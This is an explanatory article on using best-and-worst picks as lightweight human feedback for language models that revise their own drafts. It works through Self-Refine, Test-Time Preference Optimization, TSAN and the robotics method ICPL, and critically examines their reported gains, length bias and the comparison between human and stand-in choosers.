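# Best-and-Worst Selection as Minimal Human Feedback for Language Models That Revise Their Own Work

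## What is best-and-worst feedback, and where does it enter a self-refinement loop?

Best-and-worst selection is a way to give a language model feedback. The model writes several versions of the same text, a person marks the best and the worst without giving reasons, and the model uses those two marks to write new versions. The method belongs to a family of methods in which a model repeatedly revises its own work.

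Suppose a user asks for a two-minute speech for a colleague's retirement, and the model returns five drafts. One is short and opens with a story about a broken photocopier. Another lists thirty years of job titles. The user marks the photocopier draft as best and the job-title draft as worst, and the model returns five new drafts, ideally more like the best and less like the worst. The user can accept one of these or mark a new best and worst.

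Each of the five drafts is a *candidate*, one of several outputs the model produces for the same task in the same round. A *round* is one cycle of producing candidates, choosing among them and revising. A *pick* is the selection of one candidate as best or worst, without a reason, so best-and-worst selection means two picks per round. Here the photocopier draft is the *chosen* candidate and the list of job titles is the *rejected* one. The other three drafts get no mark.

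With only a best and a worst pick, the model has to guess the reasons for them. The user may have liked the story, or only its length. This guesswork is acceptable because people often recognise what they want before they can describe it. Elnashar, White and Schmidt, in *Preference-Driven Refinement of Prompts*, observe this in programmers, who know good documentation when they see it but struggle to spell out their standards. Requests for revision are also common. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found them in about 10% of 159,134 queries from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Some users name what they want changed, and others just ask for something better.

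### The basic loop

A *self-refinement loop* has three steps: generate an output, get feedback on it, revise. The standard version comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, where no person takes part. One model does all three jobs under three different prompts. It writes a draft, then a *critique* of the draft (a written account of what is good or bad in it and how to improve it), then a new draft. The prompt for each revision contains everything that came before:

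$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

Here *M* is the model, *p* the instruction to revise, *x* the task, *y* the successive drafts and *fb* the critiques. The double bars mean that the pieces are joined in order in the prompt. The loop ran for at most four revisions. Best-and-worst selection replaces each draft in this formula with a set of candidates, and each critique with a choice of the best and worst candidates.

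With GPT-4, a leading model at the time, self-written critiques raised the score on dialogue replies from 25.4 to 74.6. In mathematics the score barely changed (92.9 to 93.1), because the model could not find its own mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. Specific critiques helped more than generic ones, but how much more depended on the task. On reversing the sentiment of a review, Madaan and colleagues got a score of 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. On making code faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

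In a later survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu concluded that self-refinement is unreliable without a signal from outside the model, such as a failed software test or a retrieved document. Without such a signal, models tend to improve fluency and style more than substance, and they sometimes make their reasoning worse when they revise it. Self-critique is somewhat more reliable when the model checks a draft against explicit constraints.

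*RefineBench* gives a sense of how hard it is for models, at least those of 2025, to improve their answers without outside feedback. Lee and colleagues attached a checklist of about ten items to each of 1,000 hard problems and counted how often an answer met every item. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 29.5% of problems at the first attempt and 31.3% after four unaided revisions. The figure rose to 75.8% when the prompt included the checklist, and to 94.7% when each new prompt listed the items that the last answer had failed. So the model could usually fix an answer once it was told what was wrong. A best-and-worst pick supplies the outside signal that self-critique lacks, but it doesn't tell the model what to fix.

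### How much work each kind of feedback takes

Picks sit towards the light end of a range of things one can ask a person to do. In rough order of effort:

| Form of feedback | What the user does with the speech drafts |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Approves or disapproves of one draft |
| Pairwise comparison | Decides which of two drafts is better |
| Best-and-worst selection | Marks two drafts out of five |
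| Full ranking | Puts all five in order |
| Score | Gives each draft a number, say from 1 to 10 |
| Critique | Writes what is good or bad and how to improve it |
| Edited text | Rewrites the draft |

The third row is an old survey question that researchers outside AI call best-worst scaling. The table follows a familiar general trade-off between ease of collection and information. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes relations between outputs as easy to collect but poor in information, and scores and written feedback as harder to collect but richer in information. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that corrections, the bottom row, take relatively high effort and depend on the skill of the person making them.

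The exact order is much less certain than the table suggests. Researchers widely use comparisons in the belief that people find them easier than absolute scores, but *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes this as an assumption. Timing results are mixed. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports 10.7 seconds per item for comparisons and 27.3 for ratings in a small survey about paintings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference with image captions. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where 20 people judged the movements of simulated robots, ratings were faster, at about 14 a minute against 8.7 comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) likewise treats a thumbs up or down as potentially requiring less effort than a comparison,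 but notes that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people and does little to separate two items of similar quality.

When texts are long, the form of the feedback may have little effect on how long it takes to give, because people spend most of the time reading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports that people took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds to mark the good and bad passages in both and give reasons. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) estimated 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 1.5 to compare two summaries of it and 4 to write a summary from scratch. Best-and-worst selection requires users to read five drafts before they pick two. This is quick for slogans or pictures, but reading five long reports could easily take longer than reading one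 and writing a comment on it.

### Reward models, LLM judges and preference tuning

A *reward model* is a model trained on human comparisons to score outputs as people would. Its training data are pairs of outputs in which someone preferred one to the other. For a task *x*, the model gives each output *y* a score *h*, and the standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first:

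$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. The reward model can then score new drafts without human help, and the highest- and lowest-scoring drafts in a set of five are its best and worst picks.

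An *LLM judge* (large language model judge) does a similar job without special training. It is an ordinary language model prompted with criteria and one or more outputs to compare or score. Judges are cheaper and faster than people, and strong ones have agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). The same paper notes that the order of the candidates can affect a judge's decision and that judges favour their own text. Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are reliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of two small judges correlated at 0.53 with each other but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings.

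*Preference tuning* changes a model's weights, the numbers inside it that training sets and that determine its behaviour, so that chosen outputs become likelier than rejected ones. One route goes through a reward model: the language model writes, the reward model scores, and training pushes the weights towards higher scores. A shorter route, direct preference optimisation, works on the pairs themselves. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π₀, and minimises

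$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction measures how much more likely an output has become since training began. The loss shrinks as the chosen output's fraction grows relative to the rejected output's, and the constant β controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy.

### Into the prompt or into the weights

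The best and worst picks can be used in two ways. They can go into the model's prompt as examples for the next round of drafts. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends with the conversation unless someone saves the prompt. The picks can also become training data, which makes the effect last and extends it to other tasks and, usually, other users. A self-refinement loop in the sense of *Self-Refine* uses the prompt, as does Test-Time Preference Optimization, a method built on the best and worst of several candidates. Both uses differ from *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N candidates and keeps the best without revising it.

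Elnashar and colleagues describe a simple version of the prompt route. A developer generates several drafts of a text, such as a summary for a payment service, and copies the good passages under a heading for preferred descriptions and the bad ones under a heading for non-preferred descriptions. The developer then runs the prompt again. This feedback is a little more detailed than a best-and-worst pick because the developer selects passages instead of whole drafts.

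One large experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), partly answers which route works better. It brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier, and asked them to choose the best of four replies without knowing which model wrote which. A model tuned on the participant's own earlier ratings won 31.8% of the time, one tuned on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the untuned model 22.0%, and a model with personal information in its prompt 17.7%. Those prompts contained demographic details, and in some cases a written profile, but no chosen and rejected replies. The prompted models also wrote shorter replies, which accounted for much of their deficit. The result is evidence against describing a user to a small model in the prompt, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done with the picks themselves.

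### People and stand-in choosers

In many experiments, a *stand-in chooser* makes the picks instead of a person. It can be a reward model, an LLM judge, or a known task score such as a program's running speed. Researchers use stand-ins mostly to cut costs, since a test with 500 tasks and five rounds needs 5,000 best and worst picks, and a person would have to read every draft to make them. Stand-ins also make an experiment easier to repeat, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that human raters often agree too little on complex reasoning or code to provide a clean signal.

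These are decent reasons, but results with a stand-in are not evidence about people. Elnashar and colleagues' trial of the prompt method shows how easily the two get mixed up. Its five "participants", among them a junior developer and a product manager, were all GPT-4o playing a part, and GPT-4o also graded the quality of the results. The researchers call the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 iterations statistically significant, although their own test gives p = 0.145. Even a significant result would only have been evidence of how GPT-4o behaves when it plays these roles.

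Language models standing in for people can predict average preferences much better than individual ones. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o imitating each participant from a personal profile. Averaged over all participants, the imitations reproduced the popularity of the four models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98 or higher. They did badly on individual choices, which are what matters to a user revising a speech. After reading a participant's own four conversations, the imitation picked that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it held its own conversations instead, it picked the favourite 32% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so noise in human judgement explains only part of the shortfall.

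A stand-in for a person may also behave differently from a real one over several turns. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones on retail service tasks. With real people in the United States, the AI agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated attempts. Changing the model that simulated the customers shifted the overall success rate by up to nine points. These customers were making requests, not picking the best and worst outputs, so the figures do not carry over directly. Some studies of best-and-worst selection, including In-Context Preference Learning, avoid the problem by having people choose.

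## How does a model turn two picks into a better draft?

Drafts differ in many ways at once, so a single pick has many possible explanations. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes this as a basic problem in learning from choices. People can still guess the reasons for a choice because they know which explanations are plausible. When a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, most people would guess that small classes played a part, and nobody would guess that alphabetical order did.

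The standard formula for reward models treats every difference between two outputs as an equally plausible cause of the choice. A language model that explains the choice in words does better because it has learned from human writing what reasons people tend to have. In Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO), the model uses this ability to write the critique that the chooser didn't give, then revises its draft as though the critique came from the chooser.

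### One round, step by step

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*. It works like this:

1. The model *M* writes *N* candidates for the task *x*. A reward model *R* scores them, and they all go into a cache *C* with their scores.

2. The highest-scoring candidate in the cache becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one:

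$$y_w = \arg\max_{y \in C} R(y), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_{y \in C} R(y)$$

3. The model reads the task and both candidates and explains why one won and the other lost. Call the explanation *e*:

$$e = M(p_{\text{explain}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_w \,\|\, y_l)$$

4. The model turns the explanation into instructions *g* for improving the chosen candidate:

$$g = M(p_{\text{instruct}} \,\|\, e)$$

5. The model rewrites the chosen candidate *N* times, following the instructions:

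$$y_{\text{new}}^{(1)}, \dots, y_{\text{new}}^{(N)} \leftarrow M(p_{\text{revise}} \,\|\, y_w \,\|\, g)$$

The reward model scores the new candidates, and the procedure adds them to the cache and returns to step 2. After the last round, it outputs the highest-scoring candidate in the cache.

Li and colleagues call the explanation a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient". Both are ordinary prose in TPO, but the names come from neural network training, where the loss measures how wrong the model is and the gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights.

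The best and worst drafts are picked from the whole cache, not just from the newest drafts, so an early draft can remain the best or the worst for several rounds. The final answer can therefore never score lower than the best of the first drafts. If a person were choosing, they would have to see the last round's favourite alongside the new drafts to get the same protection.

In the main tests, *N* was five and the loop ran for two rounds of revision. Each task therefore produced 15 drafts, two explanations and two sets of instructions. A person in the reward model's place would make four picks to guide the revisions and a fifth to choose the final answer.

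### A worked example

In one of the cases that Li and colleagues print in full, the question was "How do you get water in the desert?" The chosen draft described five methods: wells, rainwater, springs and oases, desalination, and nets that catch fog. The rejected draft was a single sentence that recommended digging a hole and waiting for water to collect, or gathering the morning dew.

According to the model's explanation, the chosen draft won because it was comprehensive, detailed and practical, and the other lost because it was oversimplified. The model then generated four instructions for the revision: add real cases, discuss the limits of each method, offer more tips and cite sources. The new draft repeated the chosen one almost word for word but added an example to each method (Bedouin wells, fog nets in the Atacama). It ended with advice on saving water, including using water-efficient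 appliances, but cited no sources.

The explanation is plausible, but so are others. Digging a hole in most deserts won't produce water, so the reward model may have given the short draft a low score because its advice was bad, not because it was short. In that case, the model was wrong to conclude that the next draft should cover more rather than be more accurate.

Most of the instructions don't follow from the picks. Neither draft cited sources or gave real cases, so comparing the drafts could not have shown that the chooser wanted sources or real cases. The model added these ideas from its own standard for a good answer, which the step 4 prompt encourages with its request for creative feedback and constructive criticism. A round of TPO therefore combines interpretation of the picks with ordinary self-critique of the kind used in *Self-Refine*. All four instructions also call for more text.

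In another case, a user asked about AI tools for 2D animation, and the model's explanation was partly false. According to the explanation, the rejected draft named tools without any detail about their features, but that draft described every tool it named. The explanation also treated the chosen draft's longer list as a strength, although several of the extra entries, such as the drawing program Krita, came with no AI feature. Still, a rejected draft can evidently supply material for the revision as well as show what to avoid. This revision included Animaker, an online tool missing from the chosen draft, and described it in the same words as the rejected draft.

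### What the loop gained

The main test model was Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, a version of Meta's 2024 model trained on examples to follow instructions but not tuned on preferences. Li and colleagues also tested two preference-tuned models. The same reward model made the picks for all the results in the table. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of tasks on which an automatic judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. MATH-500 scores are the percentage of 500 mathematics problems solved.

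| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| the same with TPO | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| the same with preference tuning | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| the same with TPO | 48.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Mistral-Small (22B) | 38.5 | 45.7 | 53.8 | 57.6 |
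| the same with TPO | 60.5 | 53.4 | 72.2 | 62.2 |

The third row is close to a direct comparison between putting picks into the prompt and training the weights on them. To make the tuned model, Li and colleagues drew five answers to each training question, had the reward model mark the best and the worst, and trained on those pairs. TPO did far better than the tuned model on Arena-Hard and MATH-500 and about the same on the length-controlled score. The comparison somewhat favored TPO, because the tuned model wrote a single answer to each test question, while TPO wrote 15 and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. It would have been fairer to use best-of-15 sampling with the tuned model.

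The gain in mathematics, where self-critique alone had barely helped GPT-4, may also come from selection rather than revision. A reward model that recognises a correct solution among 15 attempts could raise the score by nine points even if the model learned nothing from the revisions. Li and colleagues did not run best-of-N sampling on MATH-500, so their figures can't separate the two effects.

The TPO paper tested the method on a random 100 tasks from three other benchmarks, with GPT-4 as judge. On average, TPO's answer, the product of 15 drafts, beat the best of 30 independent drafts in 65.2% of comparisons and the best of 60 in 57.5%. The conference poster reports that TPO beat the best of 60 in 59.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, 53.5% on Arena-Hard and 59.7% on a set of everyday assistant requests. With at most 100 comparisons per benchmark, 53.5% is indistinguishable from a tie. The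 draft count also leaves out the explanations and instructions that TPO has to write, and the judge did not correct for answer length.

Some theory supports revising instead of only sampling. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) proves, under a simplified model of how language models produce answers, that independent sampling is an inherently inefficient use of computation. It proposes instead feeding high-scoring outputs back to the model before the next attempt.

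Li and colleagues found some evidence that TPO's gains aren't limited to the reward model that chooses the answers. They graded answers to the assistant requests with the reward model from the table. The model averaged −4.1 without TPO, −0.6 when that same reward model chose the best and worst answers, and 0.1 when a different reward model chose them. The two reward models could still share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers.

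### Later rounds and weaker models

The first revision brought the largest improvement, so Li and colleagues stopped at two rounds in most tests. A larger run with 20 candidates and five rounds (120 drafts per task) raised Arena-Hard from 69.7 to 77.5, but MATH-500 only from 71.2 to 71.8.

Running more rounds can make up for generating fewer candidates in each. Four rounds of five candidates reached about the same reward score as two rounds of 15, with 25 drafts in total instead of 45, counting the first batch. The smaller total matters mainly when a person, rather than a reward model, has to read all the drafts.

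TPO also made the candidates more uniform in quality. After TPO, the untuned model's reward scores varied less across five answers than those of the preference-tuned models. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage because a stable model is less likely to produce an unexpectedly bad answer. But the closer the candidates are in quality, the harder it is for a person to pick the best and worst.

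The loop needs a model that can carry out its own instructions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, the average score of the new drafts fell over successive rounds. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction following. The cache would still have kept the final answer from getting worse, but the revisions were wasted.

### How much of the gain is length?

On AlpacaEval 2, TPO raised the main model's raw win rate by 23.7 points. The length-controlled rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long, rose by only 5.2. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gained 13.6 points on the raw rate and 2.2 on the length-controlled rate, while Mistral-Small gained 22.0 and 7.7. Across the three models, the length-controlled gain was between about a sixth and a third of the raw gain.

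The direction of the gap changed too. Before TPO, the main model's length-controlled win rate was 11 points above its raw win rate, which suggests that its answers lost some comparisons because they were shorter than the reference answers. After TPO, it was 7.5 points below, which suggests that its answers had become longer than the references.

This fits the worked examples, in which every revision made the answer longer. Some of the extra text may be useful, since a terse answer about desert water may well improve with more detail. But the Arena-Hard scores aren't corrected for length, so we can't tell from them how much of the rise of about 25 points comes from better answers. The mathematics score doesn't have this problem, because adding length to a wrong solution doesn't make it correct.

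### Is it cheaper than training?

Li and colleagues put the cost of TPO at 9.3 PFLOPs per query (a PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations) and the cost of preference-tuning the same model at 72,840. They conclude that TPO needs about 0.01% of the computation. That sets one query against a training run that serves every later query. The two costs are equal after

$$\frac{72{,}840}{9.3} \approx 7{,}800 \text{ queries,}$$

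or slightly more if one counts the cost of running the tuned model. A service with a million queries a day would get there in about 11 minutes. For tastes that most users share, training is therefore much cheaper. For one person's taste, or for a single speech, 7,800 queries is a long way off and TPO wins easily.

### Drawing on several good drafts

TPO revises one draft per round, so a good ending in an unmarked draft is not used. Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Textual Self-Attention Network*. Their method, TSAN, has the model write an analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of the four highest-scoring candidates in the cache, without using a rejected candidate. A second prompt merges their strengths into one new answer. The model then critiques that answer and writes four revisions, which go back into the cache for the next round. The name refers to attention,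 the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input, because TSAN does this weighing in prose.

Mo and colleagues ran both methods on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B-SFT and on gpt-oss 20B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. These are the scores after five rounds:

| Test | Llama alone | TPO | TSAN | gpt-oss alone | TPO | TSAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 4.9 | 22.2 | 17.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 |
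| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 3.0 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 61.6 | 63.9 | 67.9 |
| Arena-Hard 2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| MATH-500 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

TSAN was better on every test with gpt-oss, but the results with Llama were mixed. The table also shows another team's rerun of TPO. On Llama, most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 remained after the length correction this time, while the gain on a newer version of Arena-Hard almost vanished. On gpt-oss, TPO added two or three points on three tests and lost one point in mathematics. A strong model may have less to gain from the loop.

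The two teams' scores are not comparable, however. Mistral-Small on its own had a length-controlled rate of 45.7 in Li and colleagues' tests but 15.8 in Mo and colleagues', so something in the set-up must have differed a lot.

Length is an issue for TSAN as well. It raised the raw win rate of Qwen-3-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, from 68.4 to 71.7, but the length-controlled rate fell from 65.1 to 57.6. TSAN did improve Llama-3.1-8B, which had got worse under TPO. Mo and colleagues explain this by arguing that a weak model can more easily compare and combine concrete answers than act on abstract criticism. TSAN uses 11.8 PFLOPs per query, similar to TPO.

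A reward model can rank a whole cache of drafts without extra work. A person using TSAN would have to find the four best drafts each time, which takes more effort than marking the best and the worst.

Some methods work without a verbal explanation of what was wrong with the rejected output. *Test-Time Preference Optimization for Image Restoration* generates several restored versions of a damaged picture, has a person or an automatic measure select preferred and dispreferred ones, and uses these images directly to guide the restoration.

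### Does the model guess the right reasons?

TPO's experiments can't show whether the model's explanation matches the chooser's reasons, because the chooser was a reward model, which outputs a number without stating reasons. Better scores show only that the model's guesses were useful. Several other studies come closer, but none has checked the model's explanation against reasons written down by people who picked a best and a worst draft.

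The most encouraging evidence comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small network to find recurring differences between pairs of chatbot answers, such as the use of emoji or a refusal to give opinions. For each of 5,000 pairs, they compared four differences the network detected with the reason the human chooser had written down. At least one matched in 60.4% of cases, against 33.3% for four differences picked at random from those absent in the pair. So the real reason is often among the visible differences between two answers. But only one of the four differences had to match, and a model in a TPO loop may act on all four.

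*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) likewise found that human annotators broadly agreed with the reasons a language model gave for users' picks on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots. The reasons are therefore plausible, but the original voters may have had others in mind.

In a harder test, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*) split experts' written reasons for preferring one answer into separate points. They then asked 19 language models to judge the same pairs and give five reasons for each choice, and counted how many of the experts' points the models had found. The best models found only about 40%.

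One example shows that a model can make the right choice for the wrong reasons. The task was to write advertisements of under 100 characters for something called Tips. The expert preferred the second answer, mainly because the first left out the name, used hashtags and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second answer, but for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters. o3-mini had not checked their length. The larger o3 found three of the expert's four points. In a TPO loop, o3-mini's explanation would have led to more emoji and labels.

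The models in this test did not know which answer the expert had preferred, whereas in TPO the model is given the picks and then explains them. That should make TPO's task easier, although nobody has measured by how much. Training on picks alone doesn't seem to help. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge only to make the right choices, its reasons drifted further from the experts'. Including the experts' reasons in the training raised the match between the two from 25% to 37%. *R-Align* (2026) uses a similar check and treats a correct choice with the wrong reasoning as a possible lucky guess.

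A model can have a correct reason for revising a draft and still apply it poorly. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models infer general principles from people's choices, then used those principles to predict other choices. The predictions were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When two different models applied the same written principle to the same pair of answers, they favoured the same answer in 73% of cases. A single model agreed with itself in only 81% of cases. A model could be similarly inconsistent when it applies the instructions from step 4 of TPO in step 5.

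A wrong guess does less harm if the loop also keeps the chosen draft. In TPO, the new drafts start from that draft, so they keep its strengths even if the model has misidentified them, and the cache still holds it if all the revisions are worse. But all five new drafts follow the same instructions, so if the model wrongly infers that the user wants more anecdotes, all five speeches will have more anecdotes and the user can only mark the least bad one as best.

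One remedy is to show users the guess and let them correct it. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some could keep or delete three reasons the system had inferred, while others could adjust the strength of the reasons. On the dilemmas, deleting wrong reasons improved predictions of participants' other choices by 4.5 percentage points, and adjusting the strength of reasons improved them by 2.3. The corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, which is the usual situation in a revision loop.

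With films, adjusting the reasons improved predictions by 2.6 points, but keeping or deleting them brought no improvement. Participants still clearly preferred the resulting profiles of their taste to profiles based on their choices alone. People can evidently recognise themselves in a description even when it predicts their choices no better, so a user's approval of the model's explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is right. *REAR*, another method that adjusts answers without retraining, avoids the guess by starting from a preference the user has stated, so it requires a user who can put the preference into words.

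## Does it work when a person does the picking?

A reward model made the picks behind all of TPO's scores. It gives the same draft the same score every time, whereas a person may miss something or judge differently the next day. The closest test of best-and-worst selection with real people is in *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a robotics paper on a method called In-Context Preference Learning. People marked the best and worst of six videos of a simulated robot, and a language model used the two marks to write the code for training the next six robots.

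### How ICPL works

A simulated robot learns by trying out movements. A piece of code called a *reward function* scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. For a humanoid robot that should run fast, the function might add points for forward speed and an upright posture and subtract them for wasted force and extreme joint angles. The balance matters because a robot that gets too many points for staying upright may just stand still.

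ICPL leaves the writing of this code to a language model:

1. The model reads a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions.
2. Training produces one robot for each function, and a program makes a video of each robot.
3. A person watches the six videos and marks the best and the worst.
4. The model receives the two reward functions behind those videos, labelled good and bad. The prompt tells it to modify the good one and not to build on the bad one, and it writes six new functions.

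After five rounds, the person chooses the final result from the five winners. The candidates are reward functions, but the person judges them only by what the robots do and never has to read code.

The model gets other feedback besides the picks. The prompt includes a record of how each part of the two functions' scores changed during training, and the same record for every earlier winner. A second language model adds a summary of how each winner differed from the one before. The prompt also includes general advice, such as to rescale, rewrite or drop any part of the score that hardly changed during training. A model could use all this to repair a faulty reward function even if the picks were uninformative.

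### Results with a stand-in chooser

The first experiments used each task's own score, such as how fast the robot ran, to make the picks. GPT-4, which wrote the reward functions, never saw these scores. The nine tasks came from IsaacGym, a set of robot simulations, and included running with four legs (Ant) or two (Humanoid) and turning an object in a robotic hand (ShadowHand and AllegroHand).

Yu and colleagues count the picks in a full run as 49 pairwise comparisons. They compared ICPL with three older methods that train a reward model on comparisons, and gave the older methods either 49 or 15,000 comparisons. The table shows the best of the three older methods in each case. In the "no feedback" runs, GPT-4 wrote 30 reward functions without receiving any information about how they performed. Every figure for ICPL and for no feedback is the best of five runs.

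| Task | Older methods, 49 comparisons | Older methods, 15,000 | No feedback | ICPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −1.07 | −0.23 | −0.041 | −0.020 |
| Anymal | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.016 | −0.007 |
| Ant | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ShadowHand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
| AllegroHand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

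The first two rows measure errors, so scores closer to zero are better. On the other two tasks, which involve balancing a pole and a ball, every method scored the same.

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least thirtyfold, but most of that saving comes from what GPT-4 can do without the picks. With no feedback, it beat the older methods on all seven tasks in the table, even when they used 15,000 comparisons. GPT-4 can use the task description to produce roughly what a reward function for running should contain, while the older methods have to learn the goal from comparisons alone.

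The difference between the last two columns is a better measure of what feedback adds. ICPL's score was 40% higher on ShadowHand, 29% higher on Ant, 11% higher on Humanoid and 5% higher on AllegroHand. On FrankaCabinet, where the robot opens a cabinet door, feedback could not raise the score any further.

Even these gains came partly from other information in the prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the records of earlier winners and the summaries of differences, the Ant score fell from 12.04 to 10.53 and the ShadowHand score from 13.23 to 11.63. About half of the improvement over no feedback remained, but the prompt still included training records for the latest two functions. Dropping the rejected function as well had mixed effects. The missing test is a run with all the training records but random picks, which would show how much the choice of best and worst contributes.

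ICPL also did about as well as Eureka, a similar method that puts the task score in the prompt. Eureka reached 10.86 on Ant and 11.53 on ShadowHand. So a chooser who never makes a mistake may be about as useful to the model as the score.

### Results with people

For the human trials, Yu and colleagues recruited seven students aged 19 to 30 who had no experience with the tasks. Five worked on tasks from the table, and two worked on a new task, a humanoid jump. The researchers left out the two balancing tasks and FrankaCabinet, which GPT-4 could solve without feedback. They also left out Anymal, in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people couldn't tell from a video whether the dog was obeying.

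These are the scores for the remaining five tasks, with the standard deviation across five runs in brackets:

| Task | No feedback | Stand-in chooser | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 (0.32) | −0.020 (0.09) | −0.018 (0.29) |
| Ant | 9.35 (2.35) | 12.04 (1.69) | 11.14 (0.37) |
| Humanoid | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.39 (0.53) |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.74 (0.92) |
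| AllegroHand | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) | 24.13 (6.52) |

Runs with human feedback scored higher than runs without feedback on all five tasks. Yu and colleagues claim an improvement on only three, perhaps because the differences on Humanoid and AllegroHand are about 1%. Human feedback produced two-thirds of the stand-in's gain on Ant and about a third on ShadowHand.

The comparison is slightly unfair in both directions. The volunteers were at a disadvantage because they had to choose their final video by eye, while the other runs automatically counted their highest-scoring function. But the volunteers worked with GPT-4o, a newer model than the GPT-4 used in the stand-in experiments. The no-feedback scores come from those earlier experiments, so some of the volunteers' lead could be due to the newer model.

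Each score is the best of five runs, so the table is also a poor guide to a typical run. We can estimate the average roughly from the standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of five would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The average Ant run would then score about 6.6 without feedback and 10.7 with people picking, and the average ShadowHand run about 6.6 and 9.7. Five runs are too few to rely on this estimate, but it suggests that human picks may do more to prevent bad runs than to improve the best one.

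The number of people behind each score is also unclear. The description of the trials could mean either that each volunteer did one task five times or that each did all five tasks once. In the first case, every row of the table would depend on one person's judgement.

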